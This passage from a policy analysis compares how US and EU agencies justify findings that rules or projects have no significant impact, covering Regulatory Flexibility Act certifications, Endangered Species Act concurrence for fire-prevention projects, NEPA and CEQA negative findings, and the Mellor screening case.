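Courts have rejected one part of his argument, holding that the Act requires an analysis only of small entities that a rule regulates directly. The leading case is *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1985), in which a federal appeals court held that an energy regulator writing rules for large utilities did not have to analyse the effects on their small customers. The Office of Advocacy's guide acknowledges the courts' view but recommends looking at indirect effects as good policy.

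That ruling weakens Mulligan's largest number. He estimates that wrongly certified rules would have cost small entities between $200 billion and $600 billion. He attributes $60 billion to $400 billion of this to three EPA rules on vehicle emissions, because small businesses would have paid more for vehicles or gone without the ones they wanted. But the rules regulated vehicle manufacturers, so under the case law EPA could leave buyers' losses out of its certification, even if they were real and large.

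There is less guidance on what a factual basis must contain. The SBA Office of Advocacy cites two fishing cases from the 1990s as examples of courts sending rules back for lack of a truthful certification, but only one fits that description. In *Southern Offshore Fishing Association v. Daley* (1998), a federal judge in Florida rejected the government's certification that new shark quotas would not significantly affect small businesses. He left the quotas in force while officials redid the economic analysis, so the main penalty for the unsupported certification was having to do the work that a finding of significant impact would have required from the start. In the other case, *Associated Fisheries of Maine v. Daley* (1997), the appeals court upheld the government and required only a reasonable, good-faith effort to comply with the Act.

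### Thresholds, and costs that add up

Because the Act leaves its terms open, agencies have written their own definitions. GAO collected several.

| Body | "Significant" impact | "Substantial number" |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services | Average yearly impact of 3–5% or more | 5% or more of affected small entities in the industry |
| EPA | Often 1–3% of sales | Often 20% of affected small entities |
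| SBA | Typically more than 1% of revenue | Typically 20% of small entities in the industry |
| Office of Advocacy (suggestions only) | For example, more than 1% of revenue or 10% of profits | For example, 25% of small entities in the sector |
| Department of Energy | No figure | No figure |

With these definitions, two agencies can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts without either making a mistake. Suppose a rule affects 30% of the small firms in an industry and costs them 2% of their revenue. The health department could certify it, because 2% is below its threshold for a significant impact, but the SBA would normally carry out a full analysis. If a different rule affects only 10% of small firms but costs them 4% of their revenue, the SBA could certify it and the health department could not. Each certification would have a factual basis.

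A threshold can also hide severe losses. In 1999, EPA's guidelines allowed staff to presume that they could certify a rule if it seriously affected fewer than 100 small entities. An EPA official conceded to GAO that a rule costing 99 firms all their revenue would therefore appear to have no significant impact. However, the guidelines also told staff to consider a full analysis when the harm was particularly severe. Averages can hide severe losses too. If 10 of 100 equally large firms each pay 20% of their revenue and the rest pay nothing, the average cost is 2%.

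Even if all agencies used sensible figures, they could still certify many rules that together cost small firms a lot, a problem Mulligan calls "death by a thousand cuts". He imagines a small firm that has to comply with 50 rules, each costing 2% of its revenue. If a cost counts as significant only when it reaches 3% of revenue, agencies could certify all 50 rules, even though their combined cost would equal the firm's entire revenue.

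The firm would start to lose money long before the fiftieth rule. If its profits are 5% of revenue, or $50,000, the third rule would bring its total compliance costs to $60,000. Rezendes made much the same point in 2001 with an example of 100 rules that each cost half a percent of sales, or 50% in total. Cutting the threshold from 3% to 1% would therefore not solve the problem.

Both examples are hypothetical, and neither author shows how many firms face anything like this. A firm may also be able to raise its prices if its competitors face the same costs, and some rules cost much less after the first year. But the example shows a limit of written reasons. Even if all 50 certifications were accurate and thoroughly documented, the problem would remain because each rule is judged alone.

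The Act allows agencies to assess the total effect of a series of closely related rules in a single analysis, but does not require them to. EPA's Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of chemical releases that covered about 600 substances in 2001. Rezendes noted that each substance added to the Inventory, and each change to a reporting limit, counted as a separate action.

### Why EPA certified more rules after 1996

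EPA certified more rules after 1996, even though a duty to state facts might be expected to deter weak certifications. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2000) compared proposals from EPA's four main rule-writing offices before and after the panel requirement took effect at the end of June 1996. It excluded 258 routine or indirect measures that were unlikely to burden small firms, such as limits on pesticide residues, so the comparison avoids the problem of the safety zones.

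| EPA office | Certified, January 1994 to June 1996 | Certified, June 1996 to December 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic substances and pesticides | 22 of 30 (73%) | 26 of 26 (100%) |
| Air and radiation | 70 of 82 (85%) | 147 of 151 (97%) |
| Solid waste | 20 of 27 (74%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| Water | 12 of 19 (63%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| All four | 124 of 158 (78%) | 229 of 238 (96%) |

EPA officials said the agency changed its certification policy because of the 1996 law. Under the previous policy, from 1992, staff prepared an analysis whenever they expected a rule to have any impact on any small entity, but the analysis could be brief if the effects were minor. The 1996 law required a panel for every proposal that EPA did not certify. One official added that small entities could now challenge the analyses in court, which made brief ones legally risky. EPA decided that the old policy had become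 too expensive and replaced it with numerical guidelines that let staff certify many more rules.

In 1996 Congress made it more burdensome for agencies to find a significant impact, while also requiring better support for certifying that there was none. The figures therefore can't isolate the effect of the factual-basis requirement. It may have discouraged some weak certifications while the panels encouraged a larger number, or it may have had no effect. The figures also don't compare giving reasons with giving none, because agencies already had to state their reasons before 1996.

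The rise does not prove that certifications got worse, either. EPA officials called the earlier rates "artificially low" because the old policy had produced analyses for rules with trivial effects. Some of the increase probably came from ending unnecessary analyses. Despite the incentive to certify, the air and water offices carried out a full analysis and held a panel for at least four proposals that the guidelines would have let them certify. One was a rule on cleaning tank trucks and similar equipment, which the water office expected to cost 64 of 87 affected small entities at least 3% of their revenue.

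Agencies that never had to hold panels would make a better comparison, because they also had to start giving a factual basis in 1996 and small entities could take them to court too. If their certification rates stayed flat while EPA's rose, the panels would be the likely cause. Researchers would still need to grade the certifications, because a rate does not show whether the findings have support.

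Mulligan lists the 12 agencies or parts of agencies that certified the most major rules under Biden. The two that certified the highest share of their major rules, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (eight of nine) and EPA (27 of 33), are also the only two on the list that must hold panels. He sees certification as a way for them to avoid the panels. That is plausible, but the Bureau's nine rules are a tiny sample, the agencies regulate very different industries, and the Department of Education certified seven of nine even though it does not have to hold panels.

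### A certification with plenty of figures

EPA's certification of its proposed lead rule was well documented but depended heavily on an assumption about revenue. In August 1999 the agency proposed requiring companies to report their use of lead to the Toxics Release Inventory once it reached 10 pounds a year, instead of 10,000 or 25,000 pounds. EPA estimated that about 5,600 small businesses would have to report, and that the paperwork would cost a first-time filer about $7,500 in the first year. It assumed that the smallest manufacturers affected had annual revenue of $4 million. At that revenue, the cost was about 0.2% of revenue, far below EPA's 1% guideline, so the agency concluded that the rule would not significantly affect any small business.

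The $4 million figure came from companies that already filed reports. Commenters objected that firms using only 10 pounds of lead were likely to be much smaller. EPA held three public meetings and redid the analysis with data on manufacturers that did not yet report. In the electrical equipment industry, for example, a firm at the 10th percentile had revenue of about $810,000. EPA now estimated that the rule would affect 8,637 small companies and that up to 464 of them would face first-year costs of at least 1% of revenue.

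This revision still left out 33 industries that EPA had said the rule might affect, because the agency lacked data on them. GAO obtained census figures for 32 of them and counted the firms with revenue of $750,000 or less, since $7,500 is at least 1% of that. It found up to 1,098 firms beyond EPA's 464, for a total of about 1,500. This was an upper limit because some of the added firms may have used too little lead to have to report. EPA also thought 464 was too high, because filling in the form might take a small company half the estimated time and cost only $3,360.

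EPA planned to certify the rule when it estimated that no small firms would be significantly affected, and still planned to when its estimate was 464. GAO thought the agency could have reached the opposite conclusion with an estimate of 1,500, but found that both of EPA's analyses were within the discretion the Act allows. The final rule of January 2001 raised the reporting limit to 100 pounds. According to Rezendes, EPA certified it because no more than 250 of 4,100 small businesses would face a significant cost.

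Because EPA had published its reasoning, outsiders could find the weak assumption, and the agency corrected its estimate. EPA kept its finding through every correction, since nobody had set in advance how many affected firms would be too many for the rule to be certified. Small businesses also had to make their case after EPA had published and certified its proposal. A panel would have heard them earlier, when the research on accountability suggests officials are more open to changing their minds.

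### Advice without a veto

The Office of Advocacy reviews certifications as they appear, but it can only comment on them. It sent EPA 35 comment letters between fiscal years 2019 and 2023. GAO looked at the 15 letters from 2023 and found that 10 criticised a certification or the analysis of small entities. Despite frequent criticism, EPA certified all 21 of its significant rules that came under the Act in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so none of them received a full analysis. Some of the letters were really about policy, and some of the certifications were no doubt correct.

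Mulligan wants to give the office more power, in part by banning agencies from certifying major rules except in specific situations and with the chief counsel's approval. This would make weak certifications much harder to issue. But the chief counsel is a political appointee whose job is to speak for small business, and who may dislike a rule for reasons unrelated to its certification.

Another of his proposals would limit the penalties that agencies can impose on small entities for breaking a certified rule. An agency that had understated a rule's effects would lose some of its power to enforce the rule, whether or not anyone could afford to sue. However, the limit would also apply to agencies whose certifications were correct, so they might carry out unnecessary analyses to keep their powers.

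Neither review covers rules issued since January 2025, so neither can show whether certifications have improved under the administration that Mulligan serves. His standard may be difficult to apply to rules that cut costs. All the examples in his report are rules that add to businesses' burdens, and he says the Act is less clear about how much analysis other rules need. The SBA Office of Advocacy still says that a certification is unlawful if it falsely claims that the rule will reduce costs. Anyone counting recent certifications would also have to check whether agencies that promise savings for small firms estimate how many firms will benefit and by how much.

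## US wildlife findings with and without a second agency's agreement

An agency can issue a certification even if the Office of Advocacy criticises it. Under the Endangered Species Act, by contrast, an agency that finds its project unlikely to harm a protected species usually needs another agency to agree in writing. Between 2004 and 2011, the US government waived this requirement for some projects meant to prevent wildfires. Biologists from the agencies whose agreement was no longer required then graded the findings. This is about as close as real agencies have come to an experiment on requiring a second agency's agreement, although it had no control group.

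### Three possible answers

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that nothing they fund, authorise or carry out is likely to jeopardise the survival of a species the government has listed as endangered or threatened. They must also avoid destroying or damaging a listed species' critical habitat, the areas the government has designated as essential to it. The Fish and Wildlife Service oversees these duties for most land and freshwater species, while the National Marine Fisheries Service (the "fisheries service") oversees them for ocean species and fish such as salmon that spend part of their lives at sea.

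An agency planning a project chooses one of three answers for each species the project might affect. *BA Manual Chapter 12* (2025), a guide from Washington State's transport department (WSDOT), gives the same three answers and lists common mistakes in choosing among them.

| Answer | Meaning | What the second agency does |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The project will not affect the species | Nothing; the answer needs nobody's agreement |
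| May affect, not likely to adversely affect | Any effects are wholly beneficial, insignificant or discountable | Agrees in writing, or withholds its agreement |
| Likely to adversely affect | The project will probably cause some harm | Writes a formal "biological opinion" on the project |

The first two are negative findings, but only the second (a "not likely" finding, for short) requires a second agency's concurrence. Its key words are defined, unlike those of the Regulatory Flexibility Act. An effect is insignificant if nobody could meaningfully measure or detect it and it would never kill or harm an animal. An effect is discountable if it is extremely unlikely to happen. If the evidence is uncertain, officials should give the species the benefit of the doubt.

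Suppose a crew wants to thin trees on a hillside. If the nearest listed salmon live in a different river system, the finding is "no effect". If silt might reach the salmon's stream, but too little to detect, the finding is "not likely". If the crew has to drive trucks through the gravel where the salmon spawn, it is "likely". The choice between the last two often depends on how far the silt travels, so a finding is hard to check if its author did not work out that distance.

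### A shortcut for fire-prevention projects

In 2000 the government approved the National Fire Plan to reduce the risk of catastrophic wildfires, mostly through forest thinning and controlled burning of undergrowth. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2003) and the fisheries service jointly issued a rule that let land agencies make "not likely" findings for these projects on their own from January 2004. Like screening, the rule was meant to free reviewers, in this case the wildlife agencies' biologists, to work on projects more likely to do harm.

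A land agency first had to sign an agreement with the wildlife agencies. The Forest Service, which manages the national forests, and the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the other federal land, both did so in March 2004. In its agreement, the Bureau of Land Management expected that species would keep the same level of protection and that the wildlife agencies would have reached the same "not likely" findings themselves. The agreements also required training and later monitoring. Under the Forest Service agreement, experienced biologists, botanists or ecologists were responsible for the quality of each assessment. The official who could approve the project, usually a district ranger or forest supervisor, was responsible for documenting compliance with the Act.

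By the end of February 2005, 1,133 employees of the two land agencies had taken an online course and passed its exam. The agencies used the shortcut for 60 projects in the first year, 52 at the Forest Service and eight at the Bureau. The Forest Service alone had expected about 500 a year.

### The first-year scores

Arroyo, Roberson and colleagues, officials who signed for all four agencies, published the review of the first year in early 2008. The Fish and Wildlife Service had scored the assessments for 50 projects and the fisheries service those for the other ten. To pass, a document had to meet six criteria set out in the agreements:

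1. It clearly describes the project.
2. It describes the project's direct and indirect effects, including where and when they occur and the effects of any connected projects.
3. It identifies the action area.
4. It identifies every listed species and critical habitat that the project might affect.
5. It compares the effects with the places where the species live, and shows that contact is improbable or that any response will be insignificant, discountable or wholly beneficial.
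6. It relies on the best available scientific and commercial information.

The table shows how many documents failed each criterion, along with the results of a later review of the Forest Service.

| Criterion failed | Fish and Wildlife Service, year one (50) | Fisheries service, year one (10) | Fisheries service, Forest Service documents 2005–08 (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Project | 13 | 0 | 8 |
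| 2. Effects | 18 | 10 | 17 |
| 3. Action area | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| 4. Species and habitat | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| 5. Contact and response | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| 6. Best information | 15 | 10 | 17 |
| At least one | 31 | 10 | 17 |

Between them, the two reviewers found that 41 of the 60 first-year documents (68%) failed at least one criterion. The Fish and Wildlife Service passed a smaller share of the Bureau's documents (one of seven) than of the Forest Service's (18 of 43), but seven documents are too few to say much about a whole agency.

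Many of the failures came from poor descriptions of the action area. eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines this as every area a project affects directly or indirectly, "not merely the immediate area involved in the action". Smoke from a controlled burn can drift over a ridge, and silt from a logging road can wash miles downstream. Some authors described only the ground where crews would work. Others gave only the location's coordinates in the national land survey, without a map or any discussion of effects. If the author draws the area too small, the assessment may leave out an owl nesting downwind, and its finding about owls is then unsupported.

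Because the criteria depend on one another, one omission can cause several failures. For example, an author who doesn't say how far silt travels cannot define the action area, which makes it hard to say which fish the silt would reach or how they would respond. All ten of the fisheries service's documents failed the same five criteria, but those 50 failures probably reflect far fewer than 50 separate mistakes.

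Some gaps were more basic. One author mentioned clearing weeds along trails without saying whether the crew would use herbicides or how it would avoid protected plants. Others identified a breeding season but didn't compare it with the dates of the work. Several thinning plans left out how many trees would remain.

Of the 50 documents that the Fish and Wildlife Service scored, 35 met the criterion on data and 19 met all six criteria. The review's summary understates the first figure, stating that only 19 could be confirmed to have used the best available data. Elsewhere, the review reports that 18 of 52 documents passed, which appears to be the Forest Service's result alone.

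### Why one reviewer passed 38% and the other none

The Fish and Wildlife Service passed 19 of its 50 documents, and the fisheries service passed none of its 10. The two agencies scored different documents in different ways, so these figures don't show that the fisheries service is stricter.

The Fish and Wildlife Service used a method it had developed with the two land agencies. Local biologists who knew the area and its species filled in a form for each document, and regional and national staff checked that the scoring was consistent. The reviewers could request a missing map or other material if the land agency had used it to make the finding.

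The fisheries service treated each assessment as an argument, using methods from critical thinking textbooks. Its reviewers listed the author's premises, including unstated ones, for the conclusion that the project was not likely to harm salmon. Then they asked whether the premises were relevant and believable, whether together they were enough to support the conclusion, and whether the author had answered reasonable objections. They relied only on what was in the document. If the structure was unclear, they reconstructed the argument in its strongest form.

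This is a demanding test for a short report on thinning trees. The reviewers considered the premises of all ten assessments generally supportable, but failed them on the sixth criterion, largely because the assessments cited so little evidence. For example, an author might state that a strip of uncut trees would keep silt out of a stream without citing evidence that a strip of that width works.

The fisheries service was more lenient on the first criterion. It accepted all ten project descriptions because it had no other documents to compare them with, whereas the Fish and Wildlife Service rejected 13 of 50. Seven of the fisheries service's ten documents came from the Mendocino National Forest in California, so one office's habits could account for most of the failures. Comparing the agencies' strictness would require both to score the same documents, which they did not do. Arroyo and colleagues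 acknowledged some confusion about what the reviewers expected and suggested that the four agencies might develop a single method.

### Later reviews and the 2008 checklist

The National Marine Fisheries Service's next review, *Use of the ESA Section 7 Counterpart Regulations* (2011), covered projects from March 2005 to February 2008. All 17 Forest Service assessments again failed the second to sixth criteria, and this time eight also failed the first. Eight lacked the procedural checklist that the agreement required, compared with one of the ten documents in the first year.

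The review calls the lack of progress unsurprising because the first-year report and its recommendations came out only in January 2008. This is partly fair, since the report had been waiting for comments from the land agencies and nearly all of the 17 projects were over when it was published. But the wildlife agencies had already met staff in April 2006 to explain what was wrong with individual documents, and the land agencies had then increased oversight and issued more guidance. The fisheries service counted 11 of the 17 projects in 2006 and one in each of the next two years, so that advice probably came in time for some of the documents' writers to use it.

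A companion review, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Use of the ESA Section 7 Counterpart Regulations*, covers the Bureau's only project in the same three years that affected species that service oversees. The Bureau planned to thin 67 acres of forest in northern California, half a mile uphill from critical habitat for three kinds of salmon and trout. The reviewers thought the assessment described well how the work might affect the fish's habitat. However, its analysis of those effects cited no evidence, and it never defined the action area. The assessment failed the same five criteria as the others.

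In 2008 the land agencies tried to fix the documents. They produced an action plan in February and a detailed checklist in June, according to a list of dated files in the U.S. Forest Service's *ESA Counterpart Regulations and NW Project Design Criteria*. The checklist was for biologists to use when writing assessments and for the officials who approved projects to use when reading them. The first-year report had recommended this, noting that these officials might not be specialists in the Act and needed a clearer list of what to look for.

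The checklist seems to have achieved little. The Forest Service and the Bureau each reviewed their own assessments from 2008 to 2011 and found no significant improvement. The fisheries service called these reviews "cursory", and its reports give neither scores nor the number of documents, so the reviews are weak evidence about the size of any change. But the land agencies had a strong incentive to notice any improvement, since they were judging their own staff and their own remedy.

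The checklist also could not provide information that biologists lacked. A biologist using it to state how far silt would travel still had to find out, and the person checking the answer still worked for the agency that wanted the project.

### How the shortcut ended

In June 2011, both land agencies asked to end their agreements. The National Marine Fisheries Service agreed to end its agreement with the Bureau of Land Management, citing its own review, the Bureau's cursory review and how rarely staff had used the shortcut. Its Federal Register notice, *Endangered and Threatened Species; Counterpart Regulations* (2011), announced that all four agencies had agreed to revoke the 2004 agreements from 1 October. The Bureau told its field offices in December, in *Discontinued Use of the March 2004 Joint Counterpart Regulations Alternative Consultation Agreement* (2011).

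The shortcut was meant to save time but was little used, probably in part because it made the assessment harder to write. In the ordinary process, a biologist at the wildlife agency can phone the assessment's author with questions and often adds supporting information to the letter of agreement. Under the shortcut, the assessment had to be complete without that help. The ordinary process had also become faster by then, so the shortcut had less time to save.

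In 2006, Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, upheld the rule behind the agreements. She reversed that part of her decision in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Salazar* (Kessler, 2012). She found no evidence that consultation had ever delayed a fire-plan project, and noted that the government had switched from citing past delays to predicting future ones. The rule also let the land agencies decide which projects counted as fire-plan projects, and therefore how often they could proceed without asking for another agency's agreement.

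Her main concern for species was the loss of an independent opinion. She thought it was human and institutional nature to concentrate on one's own job, which for the land agencies was completing projects, but she did not accuse them of ignoring the Act. She also said that biologists from the wildlife agencies often persuaded land agencies to change a project before work began. If so, counting refusals would understate the value of concurrence, because its main benefit would come from changes the land agency made before it received agreement. Some of the evidence for this came from the Fish and Wildlife Service's own regional directors, who had an interest in keeping their role but also knew it best.

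Kessler based her ruling on the file the government had when it adopted the rule, not the later reviews. The agreements with the Forest Service and the Bureau had already ended when she ruled. The government still lost its argument that the case no longer mattered, because the rule remained in place and agencies could still sign new agreements under it.

### What the reviews can say about concurrence

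The reviews do not establish that the land agencies' findings got worse once the agencies no longer had to get agreement, because nobody scored a comparison group of assessments that had gone through ordinary consultation. Those assessments might have failed just as often when the wildlife agencies first received them. Arroyo and colleagues suggest this when they describe land agency staff as possibly still in transition from the old process, in which the two agencies could talk and correct shortcomings.

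Staff at the land agencies were used to writing for reviewers who would fill in any gaps. To judge effects on salmon, many used a table of habitat features that the National Marine Fisheries Service had designed as a general aid. The service said it had designed the table knowing that its own experts would check the results and look for anything the table had missed. Under the shortcut, the land agencies kept using the table without this expert check.

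It is therefore fairly certain that the loss of concurrence removed the stage at which someone corrected weak documents. It may also have changed how carefully authors wrote them. To measure both effects, researchers would need to compare fire projects from the same years that did and did not use the shortcut. They would have to score the first drafts to see how carefully authors worked, and then the complete files, including emails and the letter of agreement, to see what review added.

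Even that comparison would have a problem, because the shortcut was optional and staff used it far less often than planned. If they saved it for their simplest projects, the documents should have been easier than average to write, and the scores could understate the harm from losing concurrence. If it was used most by offices that disliked consultation, the scores could overstate that harm.

The reviews also contain more evidence that findings were unjustified than that they were wrong. In several first-year cases, Fish and Wildlife Service biologists agreed with a finding because they knew the project and the species, but still failed the document. In others, they couldn't follow the reasoning well enough to agree. The review does not give the number of cases of each kind, which would have been the most direct way to check the Bureau's expectation that the wildlife agencies would have made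 the same findings.

The later review of the Forest Service gives a better indication of how many findings understated the risk. The fisheries service believed that as many as five of the 17 projects might have effects too serious for a "not likely" finding. Two others appeared to have no effect at all. The remaining ten assessments did not explain the effects well enough to tell, which leaves a wide range of possible results. At most five findings (29%) understated the risk if all ten of those projects were harmless enough for a "not likely" finding, but as many as 15 (88%) could have if none were.

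Several examples are persuasive. One project involved spraying herbicides near the Snake River, with a 300-foot unsprayed strip to protect fish. The fisheries service wrote full biological opinions, which are for projects likely to cause harm, for other weed-control projects with strips of the same width. Another involved replacing a culvert, a pipe that carries a stream under a road, in water where fish lived. In a third case, the land agency had split a single plan in two, consulting the fisheries service about reclaiming a mine but assessing the roadworks under the shortcut. Two assessments found a benefit to fish by comparing the project with a catastrophic wildfire instead of with existing conditions, which would make almost any thinning project look good.

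In these cases, a reviewer whose agreement was required would probably have asked questions before work began. The projects may not have harmed any fish. The reviewers worked from documents, and the reports don't mention any visits to streams afterward to measure silt or count salmon.

The reviewers were not neutral either. They worked for the agencies whose role the shortcut had reduced, and they knew that every document they scored had been produced under it. But the land agencies had helped design the Fish and Wildlife Service's method, and their officials signed the first-year report and accepted its recommendations. The report records no dispute over the scores, though this doesn't show that the land agencies agreed with each one. The Bureau of Land Management's *Endangered Species Act (ESA) Section 7 Counterpart Regulations (CRs)* (2008), a bulletin to its staff, also noted that the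 land agencies could still decide whether to carry out the recommendations. The land agencies' own later reviews are better evidence that the criticism was fair, because they admitted that the problems had continued.

Later monitoring probably did so little because assessment authors faced almost no consequences for failing it. Reviewers scored every first-year project, so a check was likely, but the results arrived long after the decision, and the usual consequence was a meeting about how to write better assessments. The later reviews took even longer, so an author in 2005 could have waited six years for the published verdict.

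### Findings of "no effect"

Even in the ordinary process, a land agency can find that a project has no effect on a species without another agency's agreement. In borderline cases, this gives officials a reason to choose "no effect" over "not likely to adversely affect", which would require them to wait for the second agency's written agreement.

The first-year review includes two such findings, which reviewers came across because many projects involved more than one species. In one assessment, the author wrote that there might be "minor disturbance or displacement of wolves" but concluded that the project would have no effect on them. The reviewers thought the finding should have been "not likely". In the other, the author gave no information or reasons for a "no effect" finding.

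These two officials had little to gain from avoiding concurrence, because under the shortcut they didn't need it for a "not likely" finding either. They more likely confused the categories or were careless. Mistakes also included overstating possible effects. In the later review, the fisheries service questioned why some authors thought a project might affect salmon when the nearest fish were 20 miles downstream.

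Two cases are far too few to estimate how often "no effect" findings are wrong or unsupported, and both came to light by accident. The wolf finding could easily have gone unnoticed in the ordinary process, because a land agency that finds "no effect" does not have to ask the wildlife agency for a reply. A regular audit could fill this gap without requiring agreement for every finding. Each year, biologists from the wildlife agencies would draw a random sample of "no effect" files and record separately whether the reasons were adequate and whether the biologists would have reached the same finding. The first-year reviewers made both judgements about some projects, but published totals only for the adequacy of the reasons.

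## Environmental findings of no significant impact and the courts

Under the Endangered Species Act, a "not likely" finding usually needs a second agency's concurrence. Most environmental findings of no significant impact take effect without anyone else's agreement and stand unless someone affected by the project sues. US federal law, California and the European Union all rely on lawsuits to catch unjustified findings, but their courts apply different tests.

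### From assessment to finding under US federal law

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they carry out, fund or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* says the law aims to make agencies consider every significant aspect of a project's environmental impact before going ahead, and keep the public informed. The Act does not forbid harmful projects. A judge can send back an approval if the agency ignored the project's effect on a river, but cannot do so merely because the judge thinks protecting the river is more important than the project.

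An agency has three ways to comply:

- It can apply a categorical exclusion, a decision made in advance that a type of action, such as routine trail repair, normally has no significant effect.
- It can write an environmental assessment if it expects no significant effect or doesn't know. The assessment ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision to do the full study.
- It can write an environmental impact statement, which is the full study.

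A section that Congress added in 2023, reproduced in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 4336*, requires the assessment to be a "concise public document" that sets out the basis of the finding. The agency may use any reliable data source and must do new research only if that research is essential to choosing among alternatives and would not take unreasonable time or money.

*Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, an advocacy group that wants faster permits, puts full impact statements at less than 1% of reviews and environmental assessments at about 5%. In more than 99% of reviews, therefore, agencies decide that a full impact statement is not needed, although most of these decisions rely on a judgement about a whole category of actions.

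### What judges have asked agencies to explain

Judges ask whether an agency took a "hard look" at the effects, which in practice means that it considered the relevant evidence and explained its conclusion. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, reviewed the year's decisions by federal appeals courts. In the 15 cases about environmental assessments, agencies won nine, lost two and got a mixed result in four. They did better in the 12 cases about full impact statements, apparently winning ten and getting a mixed result in two. (The text gives 12 wins as well as the two mixed results, but the percentages fit ten.)

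Agencies won outright in 60% of cases about assessments and 83% of cases about impact statements. The samples are small, and opponents choose which projects to fight, so the gap may be weak evidence about the typical assessment. It is still what we would expect if shorter documents omit more that a challenger can point to.

In one of the two outright defeats, the Department of Transportation had decided that a rule on carrying liquefied natural gas by rail did not need a full study. The judges held that the department had not examined public safety closely enough. The other involved Wildlife Services, a federal programme that kills predators to protect livestock. Its assessment did not adequately explain how it had dealt with scientific uncertainty, and the judges said an agency must engage with contrary research even if the agency disagrees with it or the researchers worked somewhere else.

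The assessments in cases with mixed results had similar gaps. In an assessment of grazing, the Forest Service mentioned neighbouring herds of bighorn sheep but did not assess the combined effects on them. In another, it left out the combined effects of two forest projects in the same area. The judges could find both faults by reading the file, and did not try to work out whether the sheep would be harmed.

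In a South Carolina case, judges let agencies assume that a species was present instead of surveying the site. This is a sensible way to save money, because a survey can miss an animal that is away that day.

Losing in court often harms an agency less than one might expect. In all three of the 2025 appeals that dealt with the remedy, the judges left the agency's decision in place while it corrected the paperwork. In one, about flights over national parks, cancelling the plan at once would have left the people who won the case with less protection than before they sued. When the decision stays in place, the agency's loss from a challenge (L in the incentive formula) is some delay and the expense of a better document.

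### Findings that depend on a promise

An agency that expects a significant effect can sometimes avoid a full study by promising to reduce that effect. If a new road would wash silt into a stream, the agency might promise to build settling ponds and then find that the effect will not be significant. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued guidance on using mitigation in this way, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide by ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure.

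A finding like this may be well supported on the day the official signs it and wrong two years later because nobody maintained the ponds. The risk grows with the number of promised measures. If a finding depends on three, each with an independent 90% chance of working as planned, the chance that all three work is about 73%.

Written reasons help if they name each measure, who will carry it out and what happens if it fails. When California's state water board relies in its own reviews on a measure that another agency would impose, it must be certain that the other agency will do so (Justia, *California Code of Regulations*). Judges usually see a case before anyone knows whether the measures worked, so only later monitoring can show whether they did.

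### California's checklist

The California Environmental Quality Act covers projects that state and local agencies carry out or approve, including much private building. An official usually begins with a checklist of possible effects and marks each one "potentially significant", "less than significant with mitigation", "less than significant" or "no impact". If no significant effect remains, the agency can issue a "negative declaration", the state's version of a finding of no significant impact. Otherwise it must prepare a full environmental impact report.

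The state's sample form, printed in the Association of Environmental Professionals' *2024 CEQA Statute and Guidelines Handbook* (2024), requires a brief explanation for every answer except a "no impact" answer that the cited sources adequately support by themselves. For example, a map showing that a site lies outside an earthquake fault zone is enough for the question about fault rupture. An official who relies on facts about the particular project has to explain them. The water board requires an explanation for every answer, including "no impact".

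California's general rule is a good compromise because it lets an official skip the written explanation but still requires the official to point to something a reader can check. The Belgian form lets officials leave "no impact" unexplained on most themes, while the water board's rule could produce many explanations of unlikely impacts, such as earthquakes where none are expected.

The checklist's question about driving refers to the state's guideline on the total distance that vehicles travel. According to the *2019 CEQA Deskbook Update* (2019), the guideline is that agencies should generally presume that a project within half a mile of a major public transport stop has a less than significant effect. Suppose a developer wants to build 60 flats 0.3 miles from a railway station.

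Ticking "no impact" and citing "General Plan" would be an inadequate answer, because readers couldn't tell which page of the plan to look at or what it has to do with driving. "No impact" is probably also wrong, since some residents will own cars.

An adequate answer would be to tick "less than significant" and write: "The site is 0.3 miles from Mill Street station, an existing major stop, so the state's presumption applies. The building would have 45 parking spaces for 60 flats, and we found no sign that residents would drive unusually far." This takes a few minutes to write. An objector can measure the distance, check how often the trains run and count the parking spaces on the plans.

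Agencies must do more than complete the California Office of Planning and Research's *Appendix G Environmental Checklist Form*. A note on the form states that they must also consider substantial evidence of effects the form does not list, and that its questions are not necessarily thresholds of significance.

### The fair argument test

California's judges also make negative declarations easier to defeat. Under the "fair argument" test, an agency must prepare a full report if substantial evidence indicates that the project may have a significant effect, even if stronger evidence indicates that it won't. Facts and expert opinion based on facts count as substantial evidence, but speculation does not.

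A challenger may need to succeed on only one point to defeat a negative declaration. In *Rominger v. County of Colusa*, a 2014 appeal, the county had approved the division of a piece of land on the basis of a negative declaration with mitigation. The court rejected all but one of the neighbours' complaints about the environmental review. The declaration failed because the neighbours had shown substantial evidence that the project might significantly affect traffic at a single junction.

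Suppose one traffic engineer predicts that a project will delay drivers at a junction by five seconds, and another predicts 40. A federal judge would ask whether the agency considered the higher estimate and had a reasonable basis for preferring the lower one. A California state judge would ask only whether the higher estimate has enough factual support to be credible. If it does, the agency has to prepare the full report.

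This probably catches more real effects, because an agency can't dismiss a credible warning by finding a more reassuring expert. It must also produce more unnecessary reports, since a careful negative declaration can fail because an opponent could afford an engineer to dispute it.

### Mellor and reasons on request

The European Union's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive divides projects into two lists. Projects on the first, such as motorways, always need an assessment. For those on the second, which includes many urban developments, national authorities decide whether one is needed by screening each project or setting thresholds.

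The main ruling on reasons for a negative screening decision is the European Court of Justice's *Christopher Mellor v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2009), case C-75/08. A company wanted to build a secure hospital on a former naval base in a protected landscape in northern England. The local council first concluded that no assessment was needed, but changed its mind after receiving information from Mellor, a campaigner, and taking further advice. The central government then overruled the council.

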